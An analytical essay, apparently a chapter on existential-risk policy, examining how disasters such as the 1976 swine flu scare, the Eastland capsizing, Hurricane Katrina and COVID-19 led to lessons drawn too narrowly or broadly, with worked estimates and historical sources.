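In January 1976, influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died after an overnight hike. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair*, using official files, hearings, press reports and interviews. They sought at least three accounts of each meeting where they could. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine influenza in four cases, including the recruit who died. Investigators eventually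 found 13 sick recruits and signs that up to 500 had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

Scientists believed that a virus related to the Fort Dix strain had caused the 1918 pandemic and had gone on infecting people for about a decade. That virus provided two precedents. It had killed some 500,000 Americans in 1918–19, but it was mild when experts last saw it circulating in people, in the 1920s. No laboratory test could show how deadly the new strain was.

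Most people thought of the 1918 flu pandemic. A staff meeting at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare turned to stories about it as soon as someone described the new outbreak. Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, had heard ghastly ones from his father, a physician. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006), who directed the federal infectious disease institute at the time, remembered his mother in the 1930s scalding spit on the pavement with a kettle of boiling water. Few of these officials had lived through the pandemic, so Jervis's rule about first-hand experience has to be extended somewhat to cover memories passed down by their parents.

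The estimates of danger changed a great deal in two weeks:

| March 1976 | Who | What they thought or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most members of the vaccine advisory committee, privately | A pandemic has a 2% to 20% chance |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, from a virus related to the one that killed 450,000 Americans |
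| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The 1918 virus will return and kill one million Americans |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, though nobody knows how serious |

No new evidence explains the change. The committee members had never told each other their odds, and Mathews, Ford's health secretary, treated the risk of spread and the risk of 1918's severity as a single risk. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that they are separate. A 2% chance of spread and a 2% chance of such severity give a combined chance of only 1 in 2,500. Ford's public statement was more careful than Mathews's private note.

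Several participants also had agendas that predated the decision. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had warned in the *New York Times*, just as the CDC identified the virus, that pandemics came every eleven years and another was due soon. Cooper wanted to promote preventive medicine. The dean of a public health school hoped to raise the standing of epidemiology, and Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine, saw a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap". Neustadt and Fineberg count these agendas among the main features of the decision. They accuse nobody of bad faith, and they reject the suspicion that Ford acted to win votes.

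Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. Sencer combined manufacture and mass vaccination in one decision, which was due within two weeks because the manufacturers needed to order eggs to grow the vaccine in. On 24 March, Ford asked a room of experts whether anyone objected, and nobody did. One of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted his silence.

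Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, officials suspended vaccination on 16 December because early figures suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, was about seven times as common among vaccinated people.

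The two viruses resembled each other more closely than most past disasters resemble the future ones they are compared with. The resemblance misled people because the laboratory could identify the virus's surface proteins but could not measure its severity, which was what people feared.

### Was it the wrong decision?

Sencer, whom the next administration dismissed, later defended the programme with Millar in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. If the virus had spread, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis.

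A rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose that a pandemic like the one in 1957 would have killed 70,000 Americans and that vaccination would have saved half of them. At 2% odds, the programme would have saved an average of 700 lives, at about $190,000 each. At 20%, it would have saved an average of 7,000, at about $19,000 each. The federal road safety agency had valued a life at about $200,000 in 1972. The committee could therefore have defended the programme on its private odds, without mentioning 1918.

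Alexander's remaining question was whether to start injecting people before anyone saw the virus spread. CDC staff had rejected stockpiling the vaccine because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could carry the virus across the country faster than that. This argument was serious but weakened as the year went on. Krause recalls that officials watched the Southern Hemisphere through its winter, and that the only reports of swine flu they received were scattered cases among farmers in the American Midwest.

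Suppose that the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March and that a pandemic virus had a 20% chance of staying hidden until October. By Bayes' rule, the absence of further outbreaks by October lowers the estimate to about 2%. Someone thinking of 1918 would find that absence less reassuring because, as Sencer and Millar observe, widespread outbreaks that year came months after the first one at an army camp. If a pandemic virus had an 80% chance of staying hidden, the estimate would fall only to about 8%. People who relied on the 1918 precedent could thus discount evidence that it would not be repeated. The precedent was also a poor guide to how long a pandemic virus stays hidden, since influenza had swept much of Europe by the summer of 1918.

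Even a 2% chance might have justified going ahead with the vaccine the government had already bought. But Sencer's single decision left officials without a planned time to reconsider.

Sencer and Millar also maintain that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff raised the alarm. On this point the documents better support Neustadt and Fineberg. Mathews exaggerated the comparison with 1918 but did not introduce it. The CDC had mentioned the pandemic at a press conference in February, and Sencer's memorandum linked the new virus to 1918 near the top of its list of facts.

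### The inquiry and its client

The people involved drew different lessons from the false alarm. Sencer and Millar concluded that health officials, not presidents, should explain such programmes to the public, and that a president's sponsorship makes a programme harder to change or stop. Krause saw it as a big "fire drill" that proved the country could prepare and deliver a vaccine within ten months. He conceded that he and his colleagues may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS a few years later. He does not claim that one experience caused the other, but together they show that a lesson about speed is of little use without a way to judge the threat.

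Whoever sets an inquiry's terms chooses much of its lesson. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's official study because he wanted lessons for someone in his own job. Their chapter *Reflections* therefore deals with decisions at his level, such as how to review a programme once it has begun. An inquiry for vaccine manufacturers or state clinics would have drawn other conclusions from the same events.

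Califano had also carried a lesson from one field to another. As a young official at the Defense Department, he had read Neustadt's report to President John F. Kennedy on the cancelled Skybolt missile, which had caused an unexpected diplomatic crisis. Years later he saw the same difficulty in the swine flu programme, where officials had to decide on technical matters they could not judge for themselves, and he hired Neustadt to study it. This was a small success, but the lesson carried over from missiles to viruses because one person had worked in both departments.

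### Different accidents with the same cause

The sociologist Barry Turner looked for such shared difficulties systematically in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*. He studied the public inquiries into three outwardly different British disasters. A heap of coal waste buried a school at Aberfan, a train hit a heavy road transporter at Hixon, and fire destroyed a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. In all three he found rigid beliefs within institutions, neglected complaints from outsiders, violations of regulations, and a tendency to play down the danger as it grew. These faults build up unnoticed, in what Turner called an incubation period, until some event sets off the disaster.

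Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds call this kind of likeness isomorphism, meaning that two events look different but have the same structure. Their chapter *General organisational learning* (Toft and Reynolds, 2005) includes it among eight factors that affect whether organisations can foresee disasters and act in time. They distinguish several forms. Two incidents may begin differently but produce the same hazard. Separate companies in one industry, or branches of a single company, may share a weakness. Different industries may use the same material or procedure. For example, furniture foam that burns quickly and gives off poisonous smoke is as dangerous in a hotel as in a department store.

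The last form matters most for existential risk because it lets people apply a lesson from one hazard to another without having to claim that the two are alike. In another chapter, *Disasters as systems failures* (2005), Toft and Reynolds call it a myth that technological disasters are purely technical. Anyone who believes this myth will expect an engineering repair to be enough.

People can recognise the shared cause without removing it. Toft complains in *The Failure of Hindsight* (1992) that people often knew the cause of a disaster beforehand and did little about it. Rycraft presented a research review from the British nuclear industry, which reports that organisations learn especially badly when the causes are organisational.

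Turner started from disasters and looked backwards, so his evidence has the same weakness as a history of reform that starts from the laws. Organisations that have never had a disaster may also ignore complaints and break rules, and investigators who read enough files will find neglected warnings almost anywhere. Regulators would also find it hard to inspect for features as general as rigid beliefs.

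### A laboratory escape at four levels

A hypothetical accident shows why it matters how far officials and advocates generalise from a disaster. An air filter fails at a university laboratory studying an altered influenza strain. The strain infects a technician and spreads through the surrounding city, killing 300 people before health officials stop it. An inquiry finds that the filter's alarm had been sounding for three weeks and that staff had reported it. The scientist who let work continue depended on the project's results for his next grant.

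| The lesson concerns | Who could act | Evidence from the escape | What the reform would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| This pathogen | The health ministry, by banning or restricting work on the strain | Direct: the strain escaped, spread and killed | Every other strain, including those in the same building |
| This kind of laboratory | The biosafety regulator, through inspections and rules on alarms | Good on how the failure happened, poor on how many laboratories share the fault | Laboratories outside the category, field collection of viruses, and work abroad |
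| All work on agents able to cause a pandemic | The legislature, research funders and other governments, through independent approval of experiments | Partial: someone with a stake in the work judged its safety, which could happen in any such project | Deliberate release by people who ignore the rules, natural pandemics, and dangers outside biology |
| All technologies whose failures spread beyond control | The head of government or a new international body | Thin: one case of an ignored warning and a conflict of interest | The particular safeguards each technology needs, and any harm that does not spread |

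The escape is weak evidence that many laboratories ignore their alarms, though the regulator will be tempted to draw that conclusion. Accidents happen disproportionately in careless laboratories. If only a tenth of laboratories ignored alarms but had ten times the accident rate of the others, about 53% of accidents would still happen in that tenth. The escape is much better evidence that ignoring alarms is dangerous. To find out how common the practice is, the regulator has to inspect laboratories that have not had an accident.

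More evidence could also support the broadest lesson. If investigators found that people with a financial stake had also overruled safety warnings before a chemical leak and a dam failure, the case for independent approval would no longer rest on one laboratory. Dam engineers would still need different technical rules from virologists, but the fields could share a requirement about who signs the approval.

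The third level seems the best choice for a lasting reform. It covers most accidental releases that could be worse than this one, it follows from a fault the inquiry found, and identifiable people could carry it out. The regulator should repair the filters anyway, since this costs little and doesn't need to wait for a law.

### Stretching a lesson, and having none ready

If an advocate uses the escape to demand control of all dangerous technology, listeners may suspect that she would have made the same demand after any accident, and may then discount what she knows about laboratories. CDC staff had a similar worry in 1976, when one of them predicted accusations of "crying wolf" if no pandemic came.

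Accounts differ on how much credibility they lost. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing two years after the programme began, guessed that the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. They were much surer that officials, doctors and journalists remembered the programme as a fiasco. That may hurt advocates more, because these people decide which warnings reach a minister.

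Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If a government rightly acts whenever the chance of a pandemic is 10%, no pandemic will follow nine out of ten of its programmes, and a public that judges by outcomes will see nine failures. Officials can protect themselves somewhat by publishing the odds in advance. In 1976 Cooper refused to give Ford a figure, except once, when he offered "one to 99".

The reply to the credibility objection is that people who wait until they can prove the broad lesson leave the choice of lesson to whoever arrives with a draft bill. Kilbourne had already published a theory when the CDC identified the virus in 1976, while Alexander had only a question, which he put so mildly that several colleagues barely remembered it. Birkland's seismologists had the same advantage as Kilbourne because they had proposals ready for the next earthquake. But the best-prepared person may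 be wrong, as Kilbourne was.

An advocate can largely satisfy both the objection, which is right about claims, and the reply, which is right about preparation. She can draft a law on independent approval years before any escape and, when one happens, limit what she says it proves. Her reasons for worrying about other technologies do not depend on the filter, and she can present them separately. Campaigners faced the same choice after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. The advocate can also answer Alexander's question in the bill by requiring the regulator to inspect other laboratories within a year and stating which findings would extend or end the rule.

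## Disasters whose lessons were drawn too narrowly

Officials who draw a narrow lesson from a disaster may never see the consequences, because the danger they neglected may not strike for decades. The neglected danger struck much sooner after the Titanic sank, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009. Asteroids are a different case. Programmes to address them have been well funded since two impacts that killed nobody, while work on huge volcanic eruptions, which are much more likely, has had very little funding.

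### Lifeboats and the Eastland

When the Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912, she had 2,223 people aboard and 20 lifeboats with room for 1,178, according to *Lifeboats of the Titanic*. About 1,500 people died. The shortage was legal because British rules set the number of boats by tonnage and had no category for a ship close to her size. The obvious lesson was that every passenger should have a place in a boat.

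In response, the American Steamboat Inspection Service began the same month to set lifeboat requirements by number of passengers instead of tonnage (Christensen, 2015, *Remembering The Eastland*). The Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, had too few boats and rafts, so its passenger limit fell from 2,200 to 2,000 for the 1913 season. Congress then passed the Seamen's Act, which would require more boats from November 1915.

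In early July 1915, the owners of the passenger ship Eastland installed three lifeboats and six rafts on its top deck, adding an estimated 10 to 14 tons. Inspectors then raised its limit to 2,500 passengers. On 24 July, the ship filled to that limit for a factory's annual picnic and rolled onto its side at its dock in the Chicago River. This happened too quickly for anyone to launch a lifeboat, and 844 people died.

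Hilton (1995), in *Eastland*, argued that alterations to the ship, including the boats and rafts added after the Titanic, had made it unstable enough to capsize. His evidence is the ship's metacentric height, which measures how strongly a ship rights itself when it tilts slightly. This is the distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre, the point about which the ship in effect swings, and it shrinks as the ship becomes more top-heavy. By his figures, reported in Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, a ship like the Eastland should have had a metacentric height of two to four feet when fully loaded, but the Eastland's was four inches.

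Most of that deficit had nothing to do with the Titanic. The shipyard had shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck, and nobody tested the result. The ship nearly capsized in 1904. It gained five lifeboats over the years, two of them in 1905, and in the spring of 1915 its owners laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete on rotting decks.

By a rough calculation, the last boats and rafts raised the Eastland's centre of gravity by about an inch. Without them, her metacentric height would have been roughly five inches instead of four. A weight *w* placed at height *h* above the centre of gravity of a ship weighing *W* raises that centre by about *wh*/*W*. If the Eastland weighed 2,600 tons and her top deck was 20 feet above her centre of gravity, 12 tons of boats and rafts raised it by 12 × 20/2,600 = 0.09 feet.

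When people aboard move sideways by an average distance *x*, the ship tilts until tan θ = *wx*/(*W* × metacentric height), where *w* is now their combined weight, about 193 tons. If they moved one foot to port on average, the ship would tilt by about 13 degrees with four inches of metacentric height, 10 degrees with five inches, and only 2 degrees with two feet. The ship was already dangerous without the new boats, and they made her somewhat more so.

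The new lifeboats may have done as much harm by raising the passenger limit. The limit was 2,200 before the Titanic sank, and the new boats in effect allowed the ship to carry 300 more people. If these people stood an average of ten feet above the centre of gravity, their weight raised it another inch, making the ship less stable. The rule allowed more passengers in return for more lifeboat places, without requiring anyone to check whether the ship could safely carry both.

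The main rival explanation is ballast. The Marine Review (1915) reported that the Eastland's ballast tanks were probably empty or nearly so, and doubted that the number of passengers had much to do with the accident. FitzHenry (1935), in *The Eastland*, upheld a finding that the engineer had mishandled the tanks and that the ship was seaworthy. But the court had to accept that finding if any substantial evidence supported it, and the dispute concerned the owner's liability, not the effect of the boats. The two explanations are also compatible, because a ship with four inches of metacentric height is safe only if its engineer makes no mistakes.

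Hilton's claim that the boats contributed is therefore well supported, although the four-inch figure is a later reconstruction. Lochbaum goes further in *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?*, writing that the Eastland very likely would not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk, and that she carried boats for everybody because of new laws. This stronger version is not well supported, because the Seamen's Act was not yet in force and, by Christensen's count, her boats and rafts had room for only 776 people.

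The reform did not cover stability, though regulators knew it was a risk. The 1912 circular to inspectors also warned them about overloading and said they would be personally responsible for an accident caused by instability, but they had no means of preventing one. After the disaster, the commerce secretary asked a district inspector whether his staff could calculate the metacentric height (a measure of stability) of the ships in his district, and he said they could not. The service had no authority to order a stability test.

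The best argument for the lifeboat rule is that it suited ocean liners, which often sink slowly and far from help. But the rule addressed a narrow set of dangers and covered too many kinds of ship, including shallow lake steamers that could not carry the extra weight as safely. A. A. Schantz, a shipping executive, had warned the Senate in 1913 that the proposed law would probably make a Great Lakes ship capsize. He was right, but senators had reason to discount his warning because his company would have had to pay for the boats.

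The United States learned about ship stability only after a separate disaster, that of the Eastland. The inquiry recommended that naval architects approve ships' plans and alterations, and Congress tightened control of passenger limits in 1917, but the full reforms took many more years. Beckstead expected a lesson to carry over to disasters of the same type, but in this case it did not carry over from one kind of passenger-ship disaster to another.

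### Terrorism grants and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) inside it. The federal government also began to spend heavily on local police, fire and medical services. *Homeland Security* (2005), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, put the department's grants at $11.3 billion over four years, most of it to address terrorism. GAO released the study on 11 August 2005, eighteen days before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana.

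The largest state grant programme grew from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion in 2005, and the main programme for cities grew from about $21 million to $885 million. Together with a smaller police programme, they provided almost $2.4 billion for dealing with terrorism, about 71% of the money. Programmes that covered all hazards provided the remaining $960 million or so.

The department worked out what local services needed from 15 imagined emergencies, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. Thirty-one of the 39 local departments that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants disagreed that these focused on all hazards. One official feared that specialised equipment would end up "rotting on the shelf". GAO did not choose the local departments at random, so their answers can't be generalised to the whole country, but many of them expected floods and storms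 more than chemical weapons.

Katrina flooded about four-fifths of New Orleans. It killed about 1,400 people by the National Hurricane Center's revised count, or more than 1,800 by the older one. Thousands waited for days in the city's stadium and convention centre with little food or water.

GAO's analysis weakens the claim that the government could not rescue people from a flood because it had prepared for terrorist attacks. Of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, 30 applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as to attacks, including all 21 for responding to an emergency. A search team, for example, can look for survivors in a collapsed building whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. Only the capabilities for preventing attacks, and one for protecting vital infrastructure, were specific to terrorism.

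This is also the best defence of the reform. Prevention was a reasonable place to spend extra money because the government can stop a terrorist but not a hurricane, and the all-hazards programmes grew too, though more slowly. But the defence assumes that the grants improved the shared capabilities, which GAO found hard to assess because there were no basic, comparable standards for how well local services performed.

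Officials did plan for hurricanes. One of the 15 scenarios was a major hurricane, and in July 2004 federal, state and local planners met in Louisiana to work through an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina flooded the city a year later. At least one follow-up meeting was postponed because FEMA lacked travel money, a tiny sum compared with the terrorism grants.

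Congress found many other causes of the Hurricane Katrina disaster. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee, criticised every level of government. The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation less than a day before landfall, and FEMA had too few trained staff. *A Nation Still Unprepared*, a Senate committee's report from the same year, blamed neglected warnings, poor decisions and weak leadership. Several floodwalls designed by the Army Corps of Engineers also collapsed before the water reached the height they should have withstood, and no change to emergency grants would have fixed the walls.

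The emphasis on terrorism probably made the response worse, mainly by taking staff, money and senior officials' time away from work such as the Pam plans. It does not explain why the city flooded or why so many people were still in it. I find this the least convincing example here of a narrow lesson causing a later disaster, though it has the best figures on how narrow the lesson was.

### Britain's influenza plan

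The influenza pandemic of 2009 killed 457 people in the United Kingdom by the official count, far fewer than planners had feared. In 2011 the government revised its plans in a new strategy specifically for influenza. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023), David Cameron, who was prime minister when the strategy was published, agreed that the pandemic his government ranked among the country's gravest risks was specifically an influenza pandemic.

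Britain's planners allowed for a very deadly pandemic, but only of influenza. The National Risk Register of 2017 put possible deaths from pandemic influenza at between 20,000 and 750,000, and deaths from other new infectious diseases at up to about 100. COVID-19 was one of those other diseases, but its estimated 230,000 British deaths, according to The National (2024), fell within the range for influenza.

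The type of virus mattered because it determined whether the government should try to stop the spread or only manage its effects. People who catch influenza typically infect others about three days after being infected. For the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, the interval was five or six days. If each case infects two others, one case of influenza leads to 16 new infections in the fourth round, after 12 days. At six days per round, COVID-19 has only reached its second round by then, with four new infections. Health workers who need three days to find a contact are usually too late with influenza but often in time with COVID-19.

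| Policy | Assuming influenza | Assuming a slower virus with no drug ready |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Laboratories test the early cases, then doctors diagnose by symptoms and prescribe antiviral drugs | Laboratories must test on a large scale, since some people spread the virus without symptoms |
| Tracing | Health workers trace the first few hundred cases to learn about the virus, then stop | Health workers keep tracing, because isolating contacts can keep outbreaks small |
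| Borders | Restrictions are hardly worth their cost, as they delay the peak only slightly | Restrictions and quarantine can keep new cases down to a number that tracers can handle |

Britain's 2011 strategy said that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and cited modelling in which a 90% cut in air travel delayed the peak by only a week or two. These conclusions were sensible for influenza, but they gave Britain little reason to build large testing and tracing systems. In February 2020 its public health agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week. The gaps in border control and tracing made each other worse, because a border closure would have had limited value without tracers to deal with the cases that still got through.

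The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* contrasts Britain with Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, which had drawn on earlier coronavirus outbreaks to plan for rapid testing, tracing, quarantine and border controls. This contrast agrees with the study of countries that remembered SARS. But Britain also had a chance to learn in 2016, when its health officials rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. The exercise raised the need for plans on quarantine and contact tracing, but the national strategy did not change.

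The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (quoted in Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). The National reports that the inquiry also found a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, the inquiry found that the UK's pandemic strategy was outdated and too inflexible to adapt in 2020. The UK government says it has since changed its crisis structures.

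The planners had a good defence. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while no coronavirus was known to have caused one in that period, and the SARS outbreak had ended without becoming one. Influenza was the reasonable choice for anyone who had to plan for a single virus in 2011, and hospital plans and protective equipment were useful against both influenza and coronaviruses. The strategy also said that officials could adapt it to a disease such as SARS.

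I don't think this defence quite works, because planners could have prepared for more than one virus. They could have based their plans on how soon a virus spreads, whether people without symptoms transmit it, and whether a drug exists for it. Such a plan would have covered influenza and specified which measures to change for another virus. But testing and tracing capacity would have cost money in years when nobody needed it, and after a mild pandemic few ministers would have wanted to pay for it.

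The Inquiry found that the plan was wrong for the virus, but not how many of the 230,000 deaths a better plan would have prevented. Many other European countries also planned mainly for influenza, and their death rates varied widely, so the plan cannot explain everything. Comparisons with Taiwan and Singapore are limited because both are islands with few points of entry.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

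In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The impacts harmed nobody, so they were a warning sign rather than a warning shot. That year, a House of Representatives committee asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous objects near the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across within ten years, and it succeeded a little late. A 2005 law extended the goal to objects of 140 metres or more, with a 2020 deadline that NASA missed by a wide margin.

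The Chelyabinsk meteor was a more local warning. On 15 February 2013, a rock about 20 metres across, which nobody had detected in advance, exploded over Russia with the energy of several hundred thousand tons of TNT. It injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed none. By the end of the year, the United Nations had endorsed networks to share warnings and plan space missions, and NASA opened a planetary defence office in 2016. In 2022, NASA's DART mission, which cost over $300 million, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

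These harmless or nearly harmless events did not make governments complacent, unlike the near misses in the hurricane experiments. One likely reason is that astronomers had a proposal ready, a survey that a NASA group had designed in 1992, two years before the comet struck Jupiter. The Chelyabinsk meteor also helped a programme that was already growing. NASA's inspector general reported that the budget for near-Earth objects grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. It had already reached about $20 million in 2012, the year before the meteor.

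Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Nature* in 2022 that the world had neglected large volcanic eruptions, whose effects on the climate are comparable to those of asteroid and comet impacts. They estimated that large eruptions are hundreds of times more likely than such impacts over the next century, yet found no coordinated programme to prepare for the global effects of eruptions. They cited ice-core evidence that an eruption of magnitude 7 has about a one-in-six chance of happening this century. The last, Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people nearby. Its sulphur dimmed the sun and contributed to failed harvests in Europe and North America in 1816.

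Their ratio is easy to reproduce, but it depends on which events one compares. An asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. The one-in-six chance of an eruption the size of Tambora's is over 800 times higher. But such an asteroid would probably do much more damage than Tambora did, so an eruption of magnitude 8, ten times the size of Tambora's, is a fairer comparison. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that these happen about every 17,000 years, a chance of roughly 1 in 170 per century, which is still about 30 times the asteroid risk.

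Yet the United States budgets more for asteroids than for volcanoes. In the mid-2020s, NASA's planetary defence budget was roughly $250 million a year, much of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch later in the decade. The United States Geological Survey's volcano programme received less than $50 million. Even that figure overstates spending on the threat volcanoes pose to the world's food, because the programme mostly monitors American volcanoes for local dangers such as ash and mudflows.

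There is a strong case for the asteroid programme, though. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can usually say whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. They have found well over 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids, and none is on course to hit. If the estimated chance of such an impact was 1 in 5,000 per century before the search, it is now below 1 in 50,000. No survey could do the same for volcanoes, because nobody can predict an eruption a century ahead. Nobody knows how to stop one either. A government might therefore reasonably spend more on asteroids, even though they are the smaller risk, because it can do more about them.

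That argument justifies telescopes and spacecraft, but it does not explain why there is so little preparation for the consequences of an impact. Shoemaker-Levy 9 and Chelyabinsk prompted governments to search for objects that might hit Earth, but they could equally have prompted plans for feeding people after an impact. Grain reserves, plans for trade in a food crisis, and research on cold-tolerant crops would also help after an eruption or a nuclear war.

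The surveys also leave a gap in coverage of comets, even though a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, inspired them. Nearly all the objects that NASA catalogues are asteroids. A comet arriving from the outer solar system might be detected only months before impact. Such impacts are much rarer than asteroid impacts, so the focus on asteroids is easy to defend.

### What can be inferred from failures

The Titanic, 11 September and the British influenza plan became examples of narrow lessons because something later went wrong. Selecting cases this way may make narrow reform look worse than it is. Suppose a hundred governments each reform one field and leave ten other dangers alone, and each of those dangers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. Within ten years, about 63 of the governments would have suffered a disaster from a danger they had left alone (1 − 0.99^100). A historian could say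 that all 63 had learned too narrow a lesson.

Suppose instead that they had all chosen a general reform that cut each of the ten dangers by 10%. Disasters would still have struck about 60 of them. The historian would have nearly as many failures to write about, and might blame them on reforms too vague to fix any particular danger. A later disaster is therefore only weak evidence that a different reform would have been better.

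Records from before the later disaster partly guard against hindsight bias. Schantz predicted a capsizing two years before the Eastland disaster, GAO described the imbalance in grants before Katrina, and Exercise Alice tested a coronavirus outbreak four years before COVID-19. Cassidy and Mani are useful for the same reason, as no huge eruption has yet proved them right. These records show that people could see the gaps at the time, but the gaps may not have stood out, because officials receive many warnings and historians mostly remember the ones that came true.

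Case histories are better at showing which later hazards a lesson failed to cover. Beckstead's example was about applying lessons from influenza to nuclear war, a very different hazard. A sinking ship and a capsizing ship are very similar hazards, as are an influenza virus and a coronavirus. Reforms based on the first still fell short for the second, because they depended on the ship sinking slowly or the virus spreading too fast to trace. On this evidence, lessons can be even narrower than Beckstead suggested.

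To estimate how often lessons are drawn too narrowly, a researcher would have to choose reforms by date instead of by outcome. She could take every major safety law that one country passed in a decade, record which dangers each one covered, and only then look at what happened next. Some of the laws would probably cover far more than the disasters that prompted them, and a search that starts from later failures will seldom find those laws.

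## Reforms broader than the event that prompted them

Some disasters have led to reforms that covered far more than the disaster. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, the United States passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Such cases count against Beckstead's claim only if the disaster taught people something general. If a broad bill was already waiting, the disaster may have done little more than help it get enough votes to pass.

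### The poisoned elixir of 1937

In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. According to Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the company's pharmacist had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the reform then before Congress, put the number of deaths at between 73 and just over 90, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives 105. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the company had called it an elixir, a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

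Reformers had been trying since June 1933 to replace the food and drug law of 1906. Their aims, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history, included quality standards for food, control of cosmetics and medical devices, factory inspections and power over advertising. They had not proposed making companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Cavers recalls that the drafters kept to the FDA's existing role of catching offenders after the event, and he judged that a general licensing system could not have passed. He concedes that the poisoning might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of their bills.

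After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, who sponsored the main bill, proposed that no company sell a new drug until the government had reviewed its safety. The Senate passed his proposal without debate in May 1938. A House committee put a similar measure into the main bill, which became law in June.

The Act's breadth therefore came mostly from the bill of 1933, and the disaster added a clause about drugs. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but stalled, and that the deaths hastened the Act. Cavers, however, saw little reason at any time to doubt that some law would pass. In his account, industries went on winning concessions after the deaths. In March 1938, Congress left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties the reformers thought too weak. Apple growers, who resented limits on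 lead and arsenic sprays, won a new way to challenge regulations in court.

Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation commonly assert that new laws follow tragedies. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter claimed more narrowly that the sulfanilamide deaths did the most to bring about approval before sale. This agrees well with Cavers's account.

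The clause on new drugs covered far more than the danger that prompted it. Instead of only banning diethylene glycol from medicines, Congress required companies to satisfy officials that every new drug was safe. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which damages babies in the womb instead of poisoning the person who takes it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. As a student she had worked in the Chicago laboratory that helped to show what was wrong with the elixir. The reform that followed one disaster therefore protected people from another with a different causal mechanism, though both involved new medicines and the same agency.

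### Thalidomide and Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of prices. Wilkening (2019) recounts in *The price of pills* that drug costs had become a strain for many Americans, and the Federal Trade Commission had published a report on the antibiotics business in 1958. Higby (2017), in *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, describes the hearings as an inquiry into price fixing. Witnesses complained that companies patented minor variants of old drugs, made exaggerated claims for them and charged far more than the drugs were worth. Kefauver's bill would have made companies prove that a drug worked and, to bring prices down, license their patents to competitors after three years.

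By the summer of 1962 the bill was losing momentum, and in July Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide. The FDA had kept the drug off the market, but the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors to try on their patients. About 20,000 Americans took it. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities. President Kennedy signed the new law in October.

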